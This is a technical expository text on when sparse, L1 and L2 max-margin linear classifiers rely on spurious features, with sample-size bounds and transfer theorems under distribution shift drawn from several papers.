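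A counting argument extends this to larger groups. No weighting of nine features with p = 0.7 beats a simple majority vote, which errs 9.9 percent of the time. A given weighting is therefore right at all 1,000 points with probability at most 0.901¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. There are at most 2⁸¹ essentially different weightings of nine features and about 7 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose nine out of 400. Multiplying these three numbers shows that the probability that some set of nine spurious features separates the data is at most about 0.001.

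In this example, a k of 10 or less is safe, and at 58 or more the block almost certainly gets some weight. The point of change between these values depends on the sample, and the bounds are too rough to pinpoint it.

At a fixed sample size, a larger block can also only lower K, because it contains more groups of features to choose from. The effect is most serious for small samples. With 20 training points and p = 0.7, a spurious feature matches every label with probability 0.0008, so a block of 10,000 features should contain about eight that do. K is then 1, and even a 2-sparse classifier splits its weight equally between the invariant feature and one of the eight.

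### Soft margins

The threshold assumes a hard margin. A soft-margin SVM can allow some slack to get a smaller norm, so if the penalty C is small, it may use a spurious feature that a hard margin would exclude. When k = 2, there is room for one spurious feature, and it gets no weight exactly when C times the number of exceptions (training points where the feature disagrees with the label) is at least ½. C must therefore be at least 1/600 with about 300 exceptions among 1,000 points, and at least ½ with a single exception. A larger support adds further conditions, so it needs a C at least as large.

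Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has no such cutoff. Suppose only the invariant feature has weight. All training points then have the same loss gradient, so adding a small weight to a spurious feature that agrees with the label more often than not always lowers the total loss. The L2 penalty on a very small weight is negligible because it grows with the square of the weight. Limiting the support to k features still limits how many spurious features the classifier uses, but it uses at least one for any k above 1.

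### Above the threshold

The norm of the spurious weights is m times the invariant weight, so a group of spurious features that barely separates the data gets very little weight. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't make the classifier fail immediately.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the shift. If p falls to 0.5, the spurious features contribute noise with a standard deviation of m times the invariant feature's contribution. The error rate is then at most e^(−1/(2m²)), about 1 percent when m is one third. With k = 101, even an arbitrary group of 100 equally weighted features gives an m of about 1, which limits accuracy to roughly 84 percent. With k = 201, m is at least about 2.7 and accuracy is at most about 64 percent, not far above the unrestricted classifier's 58 percent.

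A reversed correlation is more damaging. With k = 101, m = 1 and equal weights, if p falls to 0.3, the spurious features contribute about −4 times as much as the invariant feature, and almost every prediction is wrong. Limiting the classifier to 101 of its 401 weights gives little protection here.

The training margin keeps growing as k increases, and accuracy on new data with the training value of p stays at or very near 100 percent, so neither measure reveals the problem. Someone who tunes k for the largest training margin will choose the largest k available. In this model, the safe rule is to use the smallest k that allows the classifier to separate the training data, which is 1.

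### More data in place of a limit

A spurious block can separate a sample only if the sample lacks the rare points on which the block fails. Unlimited data would include those points, and no limit on the weights would be necessary. In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) study pruning in the same data model. In an appendix, they work out what gradient descent does without pruning, assuming unlimited data, the exponential loss and small positive starting weights.

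As in the four-point dataset, each spurious weight converges to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) while the invariant weight keeps growing. Park and colleagues show that the ratio of spurious to invariant weight falls very slowly when p is close to 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 passes through the training data, the average spurious weight approached the size of the invariant weight as p rose from 0.6 to 0.99.

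For a large block, the finite training time is what matters. Park and colleagues bound the invariant weight from below by a logarithm in which the training time t (roughly the number of steps times the step size) is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(D/2). With p = 0.7 and D = 400, that factor is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 400 spurious weights soon settles near 0.42, and after a shift to p = 0.5, together they produce noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5. The invariant weight would have to reach about 17 for 98 percent accuracy, which takes a training time of about 3 × 10²² when the initial weights are small.

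A larger finite sample is not a practical way to stop the unrestricted classifier from using the block either. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote of all 400 features separates even 100 billion points with a probability above 99 percent, so that classifier would still use the block. A 1-sparse max-margin classifier avoids the block with a few dozen points.

### The L1 max-margin classifier

Limiting the L1 norm gives a similar result without anyone having to choose k. Suppose a classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 1 puts a positive weight v on a spurious feature. At a training point where that feature disagrees with the label, it contributes −v, and the other features together contribute at most 1 − v. The margin is therefore at most 1 − 2v. The invariant feature alone has a margin of 1, so if every spurious feature errs at least once in the sample, the L1 max-margin classifier gives all its weight to the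 invariant feature. (A negative weight fails in the same way, at any point where the feature agrees with the label.)

This holds for a block of any size, as long as each of its features mismatches at least one training label, because adding such features can't raise the block's L1 margin to 1. A feature matches all n labels with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one of D features does is at most D·pⁿ. This bound is at most δ when n is at least ln(D/δ)/ln(1/p). With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, that is 30 points for 400 spurious features and 52 points for a million.

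The result is weaker when the spurious features are nearly perfect predictors. At p = 0.999, about 37 percent of them match all 1,000 labels, and the L1 objective does not favor the invariant feature over these.

The argument also applies to training that minimizes a loss with an L1 penalty. Moving all the weight from the spurious features to the invariant one leaves the L1 norm unchanged and never lowers y(w·x) at any training point, so it never increases a loss that falls as y(w·x) rises. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty ignores the block at every penalty strength, provided that each spurious feature mispredicts the label at least once in the training data. With an L2 penalty, it does not.

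Coordinate descent with small steps approaches the L1 max-margin solution without an explicit penalty, whereas gradient descent approaches the L2 max-margin solution. Even with the same loss and data, the choice of training method can therefore determine whether the classifier uses the spurious block.

### Rescaled features

The L1 result depends on the scale of the features. Suppose every spurious feature takes the values B and −B, while the invariant feature stays at 1 and −1. As B grows, a spurious feature needs less weight to make the same contribution, so it adds less to the L1 norm.

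Let ρ be the block's own L1 margin at B = 1. If the invariant feature has weight a and the block has the remaining 1 − a, the best margin is

a + (1 − a)Bρ.

This is linear in a, so the best solution lies at one end of a's range. It puts all the weight on the invariant feature when Bρ is below 1 and all of it on the spurious block when Bρ is above 1.

For the example with 400 features and 1,000 points, equal weights on the block give an L1 margin of about 0.25, so ρ is at least that. It is at most about 0.49, because the smallest y(w·x) can't exceed the average, and the average can't exceed the largest average agreement of any single feature with the label, which is about 0.49 in a sample of this size. The switch therefore happens between B = 2 and B = 4, and by B = 4 the L1 classifier has almost certainly dropped the invariant feature. It then does no better than chance when p falls to 0.5,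 which is worse than the unrestricted L2 classifier.

Rescaling changes the L2 classifier more gradually. In the formula for the unrestricted classifier, m becomes Bm, so the block gets some weight at any scale. Even at B = 0.25, the norm of the block's weights is about 1.25 times the invariant weight. If the weights within the block are equal, reversing the correlation to p = 0.3 would still make the block outweigh the invariant feature by about 2.5 to 1. The L1 classifier makes no errors at B = 0.25.

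An exact limit on the number of nonzero weights is less sensitive to scale than either. If no k spurious features can separate the training data, they still can't after they are all multiplied by B, because rescaling changes the size of y(w·x) but not its sign. Any support without the invariant feature therefore fails to separate the data, and any support that includes it gets its largest margin by putting all the weight on that feature. In the example, this holds for every k up to 9 and every B, with the same 99.9 percent probability as before. It doesn't extend to k = 10, which is safe at the original scale, because ten spurious features might barely separate the data, and a large B would then make their margin exceed 1.

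| Classifier | Original scale | Spurious features four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted L2 | Uses the block | Uses the block more |
| L1 max-margin | Ignores the block | Uses only the block |
| k-sparse, k ≤ 9 | Ignores the block | Ignores the block |

The usual remedy for unequal units is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. In the shared data model, this restores B = 1 and with it the L1 result. It doesn't help if the invariant signal is mixed with other features. Suppose a rotation blends the invariant feature and 15 noise features of the same variance evenly into 16 new coordinates. Each coordinate already has a standard deviation of 1 but carries only a quarter of the label's signal. Recovering the invariant feature takes a weight of ¼ on each of the 16, which has an L1 norm of 4, so its L1 margin drops to 0.25, no better than the spurious block's. An exact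 limit of fewer than 16 nonzero weights would also rule out the purely invariant classifier.

The unrestricted classifier is rotation-invariant, so, as Nagarajan and colleagues note, their results on its failure hold for any orthogonal transformation of the features. But an L1 penalty or a limit on k can protect the invariant feature only if that feature lines up with one coordinate or a few.

### Irrelevant features and spurious ones

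Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* compares the two norms for logistic regression when most features are irrelevant to the label. With an L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed to learn well grows only logarithmically in the number of irrelevant features, so learning can succeed even with exponentially more irrelevant features than examples. Ng also proves that rotationally invariant methods, which include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, need a number of examples that grows at least linearly in the number of irrelevant features in the worst case.

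The contrast is sharper for the spurious block. The number of examples needed to ignore the block grows like ln D for the L1 max-margin classifier, but exponentially in D for the unrestricted L2 classifier, because the L2 classifier's sample has to include points on which the whole block fails.

The reasons for ignoring irrelevant and spurious features are different, though. With more training data, it becomes clear that an irrelevant feature is noise, while a spurious feature continues to predict the label. The L1 classifier ignores the spurious block because a better feature is available at the same L1 penalty per unit of weight, and changing the features' units alone can reverse that comparison.

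Ng's guarantee also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The unrestricted classifier in the shared data model does well by that standard, because it is almost never wrong until p changes. So his theorem, like the simulations of Zhu and colleagues, is evidence about noise, not shortcuts.

### A noisy invariant feature

All of these results assume an invariant feature that is never wrong in training. If it is wrong on even one example, it no longer separates the data by itself. A hard-margin classifier then has to use other features too, and spurious ones may be the most useful. One response is to combine the sparsity constraint with information about environments.

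*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this combination for linear regression with two training environments. The label is a fixed linear function of the invariant features plus noise. The spurious features are the label multiplied by coefficients that differ between environments, plus noise. Many other features are purely random. The training objective adds a penalty for features whose best predictor differs between environments, following Arjovsky and colleagues.

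Without a limit on the number of features, the penalty can be useless. Zhou and colleagues prove that when there are more features than training examples in total, a model using all the features can reach zero loss, including the penalty. Minimizing the objective then doesn't necessarily select the invariant set. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero loss without using any invariant features.

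Limiting the number of features used restores the effect of the penalty. In the version of the theorem in Zhou's (2022) conference slides, the limit equals the number of invariant features. If each environment has more than Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ) examples, where d is the total number of features and Q₁ and Q₂ are constants of the problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ the invariant set has a lower loss than every other feature set within the limit.

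The required sample size again grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but the theorem needs more information than the noiseless case. It requires knowing which environment each example came from and how many invariant features there are. In the shared data model, by contrast, any k from 1 to K gives the same classifier, and the examples can all come from one environment.

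## What can be guaranteed for sparse classifiers in general

The results on the spurious block depend on the details of the shared data model, but Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for any data in which the true rule is k-sparse and certain features keep their distribution after training. It covers every k-sparse rule that fits the training data, including the k-sparse max-margin classifier.

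### Grue and the red pixel

They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds not examined before that date.

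A classifier that tells cats from dogs faces the same problem. Suppose one pixel is never red in the training pictures. A rule that gives the right answer except when that pixel is red makes no training errors, but it fails on every picture where the pixel is red.

Aaronson and colleagues favor the ordinary rules because they are sparser. "Green" depends only on color, while "grue" also depends on the date. Counting features requires a fixed list of them, because someone who took "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic would need the date to define "green". The paper therefore assumes that a learner observes the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels.

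### The transfer theorem

Let n be the number of features and m the number of training examples. A true rule f labels every example, both in training and in use, and depends on at most k features. The learner picks a rule h that also depends on at most k features and makes no training errors. Let A be the set of all features that f or h uses, which has at most 2k members. Theorem 3 states that if

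m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such h satisfies

Pr[h(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

on every test distribution that gives the features in A the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way. The number d is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on k given features, meaning the largest number of points that these rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers without a constant term, d = k.

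The learner doesn't need to know which features f uses, but the test distributions that the guarantee covers depend on which h the learner picks.

The proof begins with ordinary generalization, where the test data come from the training distribution. If there were only N possible rules, a rule with an error rate above ε would fit m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule fits is at most N·e^(−εm), which is at most δ once m ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so Aaronson and colleagues use a 1989 theorem of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, in which the VC dimension replaces ln N, up to a logarithmic factor.

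The proof then bounds the VC dimension of all the k-sparse rules together. There are at most n^k possible supports, so if V points can receive all 2^V labelings, the rules on some single support must produce at least 2^V/n^k of them. But rules with VC dimension d can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^V labelings once V is much larger than 2d. Comparing the two counts gives V ≤ 4d + 10k ln n. The k ln n term appears because the learner has to search for the features, and it would be absent if the learner knew the right support in advance.

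Whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, h and f are equally likely to disagree in both, so the test error is also at most ε.

### The price of searching for features

The constants in this bound are too loose to be useful for small problems. With 401 features and k = 10, it gives a VC dimension of at most 639, but linear classifiers on 401 features have a VC dimension of 401 even without a sparsity limit. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove that the VC dimension of k-sparse linear classifiers lies between k log₂(2n/k) and 2k log₂(en/k), which is between 64 and 135 in this example.

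The lower bound shows that searching over many features can lead to overfitting. Ahsen and Vidyasagar (2017), in *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing Based on Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, construct an example for k = 1. They arrange 21 data points with 2²⁰ features (about a million) so that for every possible labeling, some feature or its opposite matches all 21 labels. In this case, a perfect fit by one feature is no evidence that the feature matters.

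They also give a sample-size formula with explicit constants. Combined with the upper bound of Abramovich and Grinshtein, it gives these numbers of examples for a test error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence:

| Features | Limit k | VC dimension at most | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 1 | 20 | 28,000 |
| 401 | 10 | 135 | 190,000 |
| 401 | none | 401 | 560,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 42 | 59,000 |
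| 1,000,000 | 10 | 361 | 510,000 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 1,000,000 | 1.4 billion |

Increasing the number of features from 401 to a million multiplies the requirement by less than three when k = 10, but by about 2,500 without a sparsity limit.

The formula has to hold for every possible dataset, so it overstates how many examples most problems need. When every feature is +1 or −1, we can count the rules instead. With 401 features, there are 802 rules that use a single feature or its opposite, so ln(802/0.01)/0.05 ≈ 226 examples are enough. For rules that use nine features, the earlier count of weightings and supports gives about 2,000 examples.

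These results concern how much data is enough, not how to find a k-sparse rule that fits the data. Ahsen and Vidyasagar use an L1 support vector machine in place of an exact search for such a rule. The guarantee for a given k applies to the resulting classifier only if it has at most k nonzero weights and makes no training errors.

### When the learned rule uses a spurious feature

The set A includes the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. So if h uses a spurious feature, the guarantee applies only if that feature keeps the relation it had in training to the other features in A, which spurious features may not do. The theorem doesn't show that a sparse learner avoids spurious features.

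Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which a feature is constant during training. Suppose the correct label is the value of x₁, and a classifier h returns x₁ when x₂ = 0 but the opposite when x₂ = 1. If x₂ is always 0 in training and always 1 in testing, h makes no errors in training and is always wrong in testing, even though the distribution of x₁ is the same in both. This h is the "grue" hypothesis, with x₂ in place of the date. Because h uses two features, a sparsity limit excludes it only if classifiers are restricted to one.

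In the shared data model, whether the theorem applies depends on the joint distribution of the features. If the two labels are equally common, each spurious feature is +1 half the time at every agreement rate p, so comparing the features one at a time would reveal no shift. The paper's experiment on census data makes only this kind of comparison, and Aaronson and colleagues note that it doesn't verify the theorem's condition. The theorem covers every value of p if h uses only the invariant feature, but only the training value if one spurious feature also affects its predictions.

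Showing that the learner will choose the right features therefore requires a separate argument. In the shared data model, the max-margin rule selects them when k is small, because the invariant feature alone then gives the largest margin.

### Partial overlap

Theorem 4 relaxes the requirement of an exact match. It assumes instead that the training and test distributions have overlap r, which means that any event that involves only the features in A and has test probability at least ε is at least r times as likely in training as in testing. The required sample size then grows by a factor of 1/r, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of the test distribution must err on at least a fraction rε of the training distribution, so learning to an error below rε rules it out.

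Suppose p falls from 0.7 in training to 0.3 in use and h depends on one spurious feature. This feature disagrees with the label 30 percent of the time in training and 70 percent of the time in use, so r is 3/7 and the learner needs about 2.3 times as many examples. If h depends on nine spurious features, all nine disagree with the label with probability 0.00002 in training and 0.04 in use. With ε = 0.01, r is about 0.0005, and the learner needs about 2,000 times as many examples.

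Even when a sparse rule uses spurious features, it can withstand a shift much more easily if it uses only a few. The training data must contain enough exceptions to expose a bad rule, and examples that combine many exceptions are rare. If a spurious feature always agrees with the label in training but sometimes disagrees with it in deployment, r is zero and no amount of training data is enough.

### When no sparse rule is perfect

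Real labels are rarely an exact function of a few features. Theorem 9 therefore allows arbitrary labels and compares h with the best available rule. Let opt be the lowest training error of any k-sparse rule. Let f* be the k-sparse rule with the smallest sum of training and test errors, and call that sum λ. If h has the fewest errors on the training sample, and the distributions have overlap r on the features used by h and f*, then with high probability the test error of h is at most

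(opt + λ)/r + ε.

The required number of examples now grows like 1/(r²ε²). In training, h and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most a fraction of about opt plus the training error of f*. On the test distribution, this fraction is at most 1/r times as large, and adding the test error of f* gives the bound.

When the labels are noisy, even a modest mismatch in the relevant features makes the guarantee weak. Suppose opt is 5 percent and f* errs on 6 percent of examples in both distributions. With r = 1, the bound is 17 percent plus ε, almost three times the error of f*. With r = 0.5, it is 34 percent plus ε, and with r = 0.34, it is no better than guessing.

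This theorem also doesn't apply directly to soft-margin classifiers. It assumes that h minimizes the number of training errors, while a support vector machine minimizes a combination of slack and norm.

### The missing role of the margin

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a 2025 talk, Aaronson asked whether sparsity or a maximum-margin principle could explain why models often succeed on data unlike their training data. He regards alignment as a problem of this kind, because a model that behaves well in testing must keep doing so after deployment. The 2026 paper deals with sparsity and lists the role of the margin as an open problem. Its guarantee is the same for every k-sparse rule that makes no training errors, however small the margin.

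Maximizing the margin can matter in cases the theorem doesn't cover. If a feature is 0 throughout training, any nonzero weight on it increases the norm without raising y(w·x), so a max-margin classifier sets that weight to zero. Other linear classifiers that fit the same data might give the feature a nonzero weight, and they could fail when it becomes 1.

The margin alone is a poor guide to generalization, however. Ng points out that generalization depends on the margin divided by the diameter of the data, and the diameter grows as features are added. In the earlier example with 400 spurious features and p = 0.7, the unrestricted classifier's margin is at most about 8 and each data point has length √401, or about 20, so the ratio of margin to length is at most about 0.4. A classifier restricted to the invariant feature has a margin of 1 on points of length 1, so its ratio is 1. The sparse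 classifier is better by this measure, but a classifier restricted to any spurious feature that matches every training label would also have a ratio of 1.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

Aaronson and colleagues replace sparse rules with "subspace juntas" to remove sparsity's dependence on the choice of coordinates. A k-subspace junta has the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows and g is a function of k numbers. The rule can use every input feature, but only through k weighted sums. Their Theorem 5 has the same form as the one for sparse rules, except that A is now the subspace spanned by the rows of h's W and f's W together. The data's projection onto A must have the same distribution in training and testing.

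For linear classifiers, this change removes the restriction entirely. The sign of w·x depends on a single weighted sum, so every linear classifier without a constant term is a 1-subspace junta, including one that spreads its weight over 400 spurious features. This class has VC dimension n, so the required sample size grows in proportion to n instead of k log n. In the table above, the row for ten features out of a million would be the same as the row with no limit.

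The idea is more useful for nonlinear rules. If g combines t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, the VC dimension is at most

2(kn + t·(k+ℓ choose ℓ)) log(12t(ℓ+1)).

This grows linearly with n, whereas a bound for general polynomial rules of degree ℓ grows like n^ℓ. Networks with piecewise polynomial activations, including ReLU networks, belong to this kind of class. Some restriction on g is necessary, because even one fixed g can make the VC dimension infinite. For example, if g alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals, choosing the direction of w is enough to give any labels to the points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line.

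The linear growth with n results from ignoring the coordinates. Ng's lower bound for rotationally invariant methods also grows linearly with n, even though the label in his problem depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. In his simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error of L2 logistic regression rose quickly toward one half as he added irrelevant features, while L1 logistic regression still had a low error with 1,000 features.

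### Comparison with domain-adaptation bounds

Earlier theory usually measures the distance between the training and test distributions for a whole class of rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, apart from sampling error, every rule h in the class satisfies

test error of h ≤ training error of h + Δ + λ,

where λ is again the smallest sum of training and test errors for any single rule in the class. Δ is the largest change, between training and testing, in the probability that two rules in the class disagree. (In their notation, it is half the HΔH-divergence.)

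Because Δ covers all pairs of rules, a shift in a feature that h ignores still weakens the bound. In the shared data model with 1-sparse rules, if p falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the invariant feature and any spurious feature disagree 70 percent of the time instead of 30, so Δ is 0.4. The bound on the invariant classifier's error is then 40 percent, although the classifier makes no errors. If the rules instead include all linear classifiers on 400 spurious features, Δ is close to 1, because a vote over those features goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. In both cases, the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues bounds the invariant classifier's error by ε.

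More training data can't reduce Δ, but it can make up for an overlap r below 1 when some sparse rule is perfect in both distributions. However, one can estimate Δ from unlabeled examples of both distributions by training a classifier to tell them apart, while checking the sparse theorem's condition requires knowing which features the true rule uses.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that neither a small distance between the distributions nor a small λ is enough alone, even if each input has the same correct label in training and testing. In one example, training and test points alternate along a line. All the training points have label 0 and all the test points have label 1, so no method can learn the test labels from the training data.

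*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the distance depend on the learned rule by comparing that one rule with every rule in a class, which is closer to the approach of Aaronson and colleagues. For the invariant classifier in the 1-sparse example, this distance is still 0.4, because the class includes rules based on spurious features. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) instead lets the learner test unlabeled data from the new distribution and gives a guarantee only if the data pass.

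## Cases in which sparsity selects or keeps the spurious feature

In the shared data model, a sparse max-margin classifier ignores the spurious block because the invariant feature occupies a single coordinate and predicts the label correctly at every training point. If either condition fails, a sparsity limit can select the spurious feature or rule out every good classifier. Some researchers conclude that a classifier is safer when it relies on many features rather than few.

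### One strong spurious feature and many weak invariant ones

Suppose the features in the shared data model exchange roles. One spurious feature now equals the label at all 1,000 training points, and 400 invariant features each agree with the label 70 percent of the time, both in training and in use. (The numbers for this mirrored example are direct calculations from the model, not results from a paper.)

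On these data, the 1-sparse max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature, because that feature alone gives a margin of 1, while each invariant feature is wrong at about 300 training points. The L1 classifier also puts all its weight on the spurious feature, because every other feature is wrong at least once. When the spurious feature flips, both classifiers are wrong on every example. The same almost certainly happens for any k up to 10, since nine of the weak features can't separate the training data.

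The unrestricted classifier stays above 99.9 percent accuracy after the flip. The invariant features alone achieve a margin m of at least about 5, so the weight on the spurious feature, 1/√(1 + m²), is at most about 0.2. After the flip, this feature subtracts at most about 0.2 from y(w·x), while the invariant features still add at least 4.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

No method can do well after the shift on both the original and the mirrored data without further information. The training data are identical, with one feature that always matches the label and 400 that match it 70 percent of the time. The shift lowers p from 0.7 to 0.3 in the original and flips the strong feature in the mirrored version, so the shifted data are also identical except that every label is reversed. Any classifier's accuracy on one shifted dataset is therefore 100 percent minus its accuracy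 on the other. The 1-sparse classifier gets 100 percent on the original and 0 percent on the mirrored version, and the unrestricted classifier gets almost 0 and almost 100.

Loosening the limit helps on the mirrored data. With k = 101, the classifier can add 100 invariant features to the spurious one. If their weights are equal, m is about 1, so the spurious weight and the norm of the invariant weights are both about 0.71. Accuracy after the flip is then about 99.9 percent. In the original model, the same k gave almost no protection against a reversed correlation.

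A small k would be inadequate even if the spurious feature were removed by hand. The best classifier on nine of the invariant features is wrong 9.9 percent of the time, while a vote of all 400 is almost never wrong.

Photographs may well resemble the mirrored example. The color of the ground is a single feature that a classifier can detect in almost any part of the background. The animal's shape consists of many partial clues, such as horns, muzzle and legs, and the pose can hide any of them. A limit on the number of features then favors the ground's color over the animal's shape.

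Real backgrounds have exceptions, but these don't necessarily change the choice. If the ground matches the label in 95 percent of the training pictures, the 1-sparse classifier with the fewest training errors still uses it, because each animal feature errs 30 percent of the time. An L1 penalty has a similar effect. Suppose someone starts logistic regression with a penalty so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it gradually. The first feature to receive weight is the one whose product with the label has the largest average, which is 0.9 for the ground and 0.4 for each animal feature. (With exceptions in the data, the unrestricted classifier can use the ground too, through the geometric skew.)

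### Rotated features

Rotating the coordinates can turn the original example, where sparsity helps, into one where it hurts. A rotation preserves L2 norms, so the unrestricted classifier's predictions stay the same, but a sparse classifier's predictions may change. In the earlier example with 16 blended coordinates, a rotation made the invariant direction dense. A rotation can also make the spurious direction sparse.

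In the original model with 400 spurious features and p = 0.7, we can rotate the spurious block so that one new coordinate equals the sum of the 400 features divided by 20. A 1-sparse classifier on this coordinate has the same margin as equal weights on the whole block, about 5, so the max-margin rule selects that coordinate over the invariant feature. The L1 classifier also gives the invariant feature no weight. If p falls to 0.3, almost every prediction is wrong.

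Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation lowers the new coordinate's margin to about 0.6, so the classifier selects the invariant feature again. But this remedy depends on a perfect invariant feature. If that feature is wrong at even one training point, it can't separate the data alone, while the spurious coordinate still can.

Principal component analysis, a common preprocessing step, can produce such a rotation. It rotates the data so that the first coordinate has the largest possible variance. In this example, with unlimited data, the first component has about 98.5 percent of its squared weight on the spurious block. Most of the invariant feature ends up in the component with the smallest variance, about 0.013, so keeping only the leading components discards most of that feature.

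*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* measures how rotation affects several learning methods, though none of them is a sparse classifier. Each test problem has a second version in which a random rotation, the same in every environment, mixes all the features. The closest method to sparse selection is ANDMask, which updates the model only along coordinates where the loss gradients from most environments have the same sign. In one problem, five invariant features separate the classes by a small margin and five spurious ones by a large margin that changes between environments. With three environments, ANDMask's error averaged about 34 percent on the original version and 47 percent on the rotated one, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

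IRMv1, the practical form of Arjovsky and colleagues' method, did no better than guessing on either version with three environments. With about six, one more than the number of spurious features, it came close to the best achievable error on both versions. ANDMask also did well with about six environments, but only in the original coordinates. The comparison did not include methods that search over subsets of features, because a rotated problem first requires learning a new representation.

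*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses rotated versions of the same problems to test methods that look for an invariant subspace, which need not align with any coordinate axis.

### Noisy features and the cost of separating the data

Noise can make both sparse and dense classifiers rely on a spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that for some high-dimensional data, every method that separates the training points with enough margin relies on the spurious feature, even if it uses labels showing which environment each point came from.

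Their data have two equally common labels, and each input is

x = y μ_inv + θ y μ_sp + noise.

The perpendicular vectors μ_inv and μ_sp carry the invariant and spurious signals. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. Each environment has a θ between −1 and 1 that sets the strength and sign of its spurious correlation. Training uses N examples, N₁ with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ with some other value θ₂. The robust error is a classifier's highest error rate over all θ from −1 to 1. The normalized margin is the ordinary margin divided by σ√d, roughly the length of an input.

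The theorem assumes the following:

- Each environment has more than 65 examples.
- The required normalized margin γ is positive and at most 1/(4√N).
- θ₂ is greater than −N₁γ/√(288N₂).

For any target error ε, there are then signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N such that three statements each hold with probability at least 99 percent. A two-stage method that uses the environment labels achieves a robust error below ε. The average of yx over the training points, used as a weight vector, separates the data with a normalized margin above 1/(4√N). If the directions of μ_inv and μ_sp are drawn at random, any learned classifier that separates the data with normalized margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

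A separate proposition gives explicit conditions for this failure. Write r_inv and r_sp for the lengths of μ_inv and μ_sp, and set σ² = 1/d. The failure has probability at least 1 − δ if

r_inv² and r_sp² are at most c/N,

r_sp²/r_inv² ≥ C(1 + √N₂/(N₁γ)), and

d ≥ C′ N ln(1/δ)/(γ²N₁²r_inv²),

where c, C and C′ are fixed constants. For example, with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and the largest allowed γ, θ₂ must be above about −0.04. The proof takes C to be at least 32, so μ_sp must be about nine times as long as μ_inv.

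If the second environment is very small, with N₂ at most N₁²γ²/288, the result also holds for every θ₂, so the two signals can have similar strength. At the largest γ, at most about one example in 4,600 can come from the second environment. Since that environment must have more than 65 examples, the training set must then have over 300,000.

The proof starts from the error formula, in which accuracy at a given θ depends on w·μ_inv + θ(w·μ_sp), divided by the noise. If w·μ_sp ≥ w·μ_inv > 0, some negative θ makes this sum zero, and the classifier is then right only half the time.

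The next step limits w to linear combinations of the training points. The directions of μ_inv and μ_sp are random, so the data give no information about their components outside the span of these points. Any component of w outside that span is therefore a guess in d − N dimensions, and in high dimensions such a guess is almost perpendicular to both signals.

We can therefore write w as a sum of terms β_i y_i x_i, one per training point. The noise vectors of different points are nearly perpendicular and have length about 1, so y_i(w·x_i) is roughly β_i, and each β_i must be positive for w to separate the data. But every point from the first environment also adds a multiple of μ_sp to w. Negative coefficients on some of those points could cancel this contribution, but would put those points on the wrong side of the boundary. Points from the second environment could cancel it if θ₂ were sufficiently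 negative, but the condition on θ₂ rules this out.

Some classifiers separate the data and ignore the spurious signal. Wald and colleagues found one by removing μ_sp from the training data before fitting. No method can reliably find one from the original data, because too many other classifiers fit equally well.

### The two-stage remedy

The successful method gives up on separating the training data. It splits each environment's examples in half and uses the first half to compute the average of yx, which gives one weight vector per environment:

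w₁ ≈ μ_inv + θ₁μ_sp and w₂ ≈ μ_inv + θ₂μ_sp.

It then uses the held-out half to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, for the final weight vector v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. It chooses them to maximize the average of y times the score, while requiring that the positive examples of both environments have the same average score and that neither number exceed 1 in magnitude. With unlimited data, the equal-score condition forces v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, so the spurious part cancels.

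For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = ½, the solution is v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1, which leaves ½μ_inv. The negative v₁ means negative coefficients on the first environment's points, which a classifier that separates the training data can't have. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorize its examples, and the condition still constrains the solution. The guarantee assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ differ by more than 0.1. If they were equal, nothing would distinguish the spurious signal from the invariant one.

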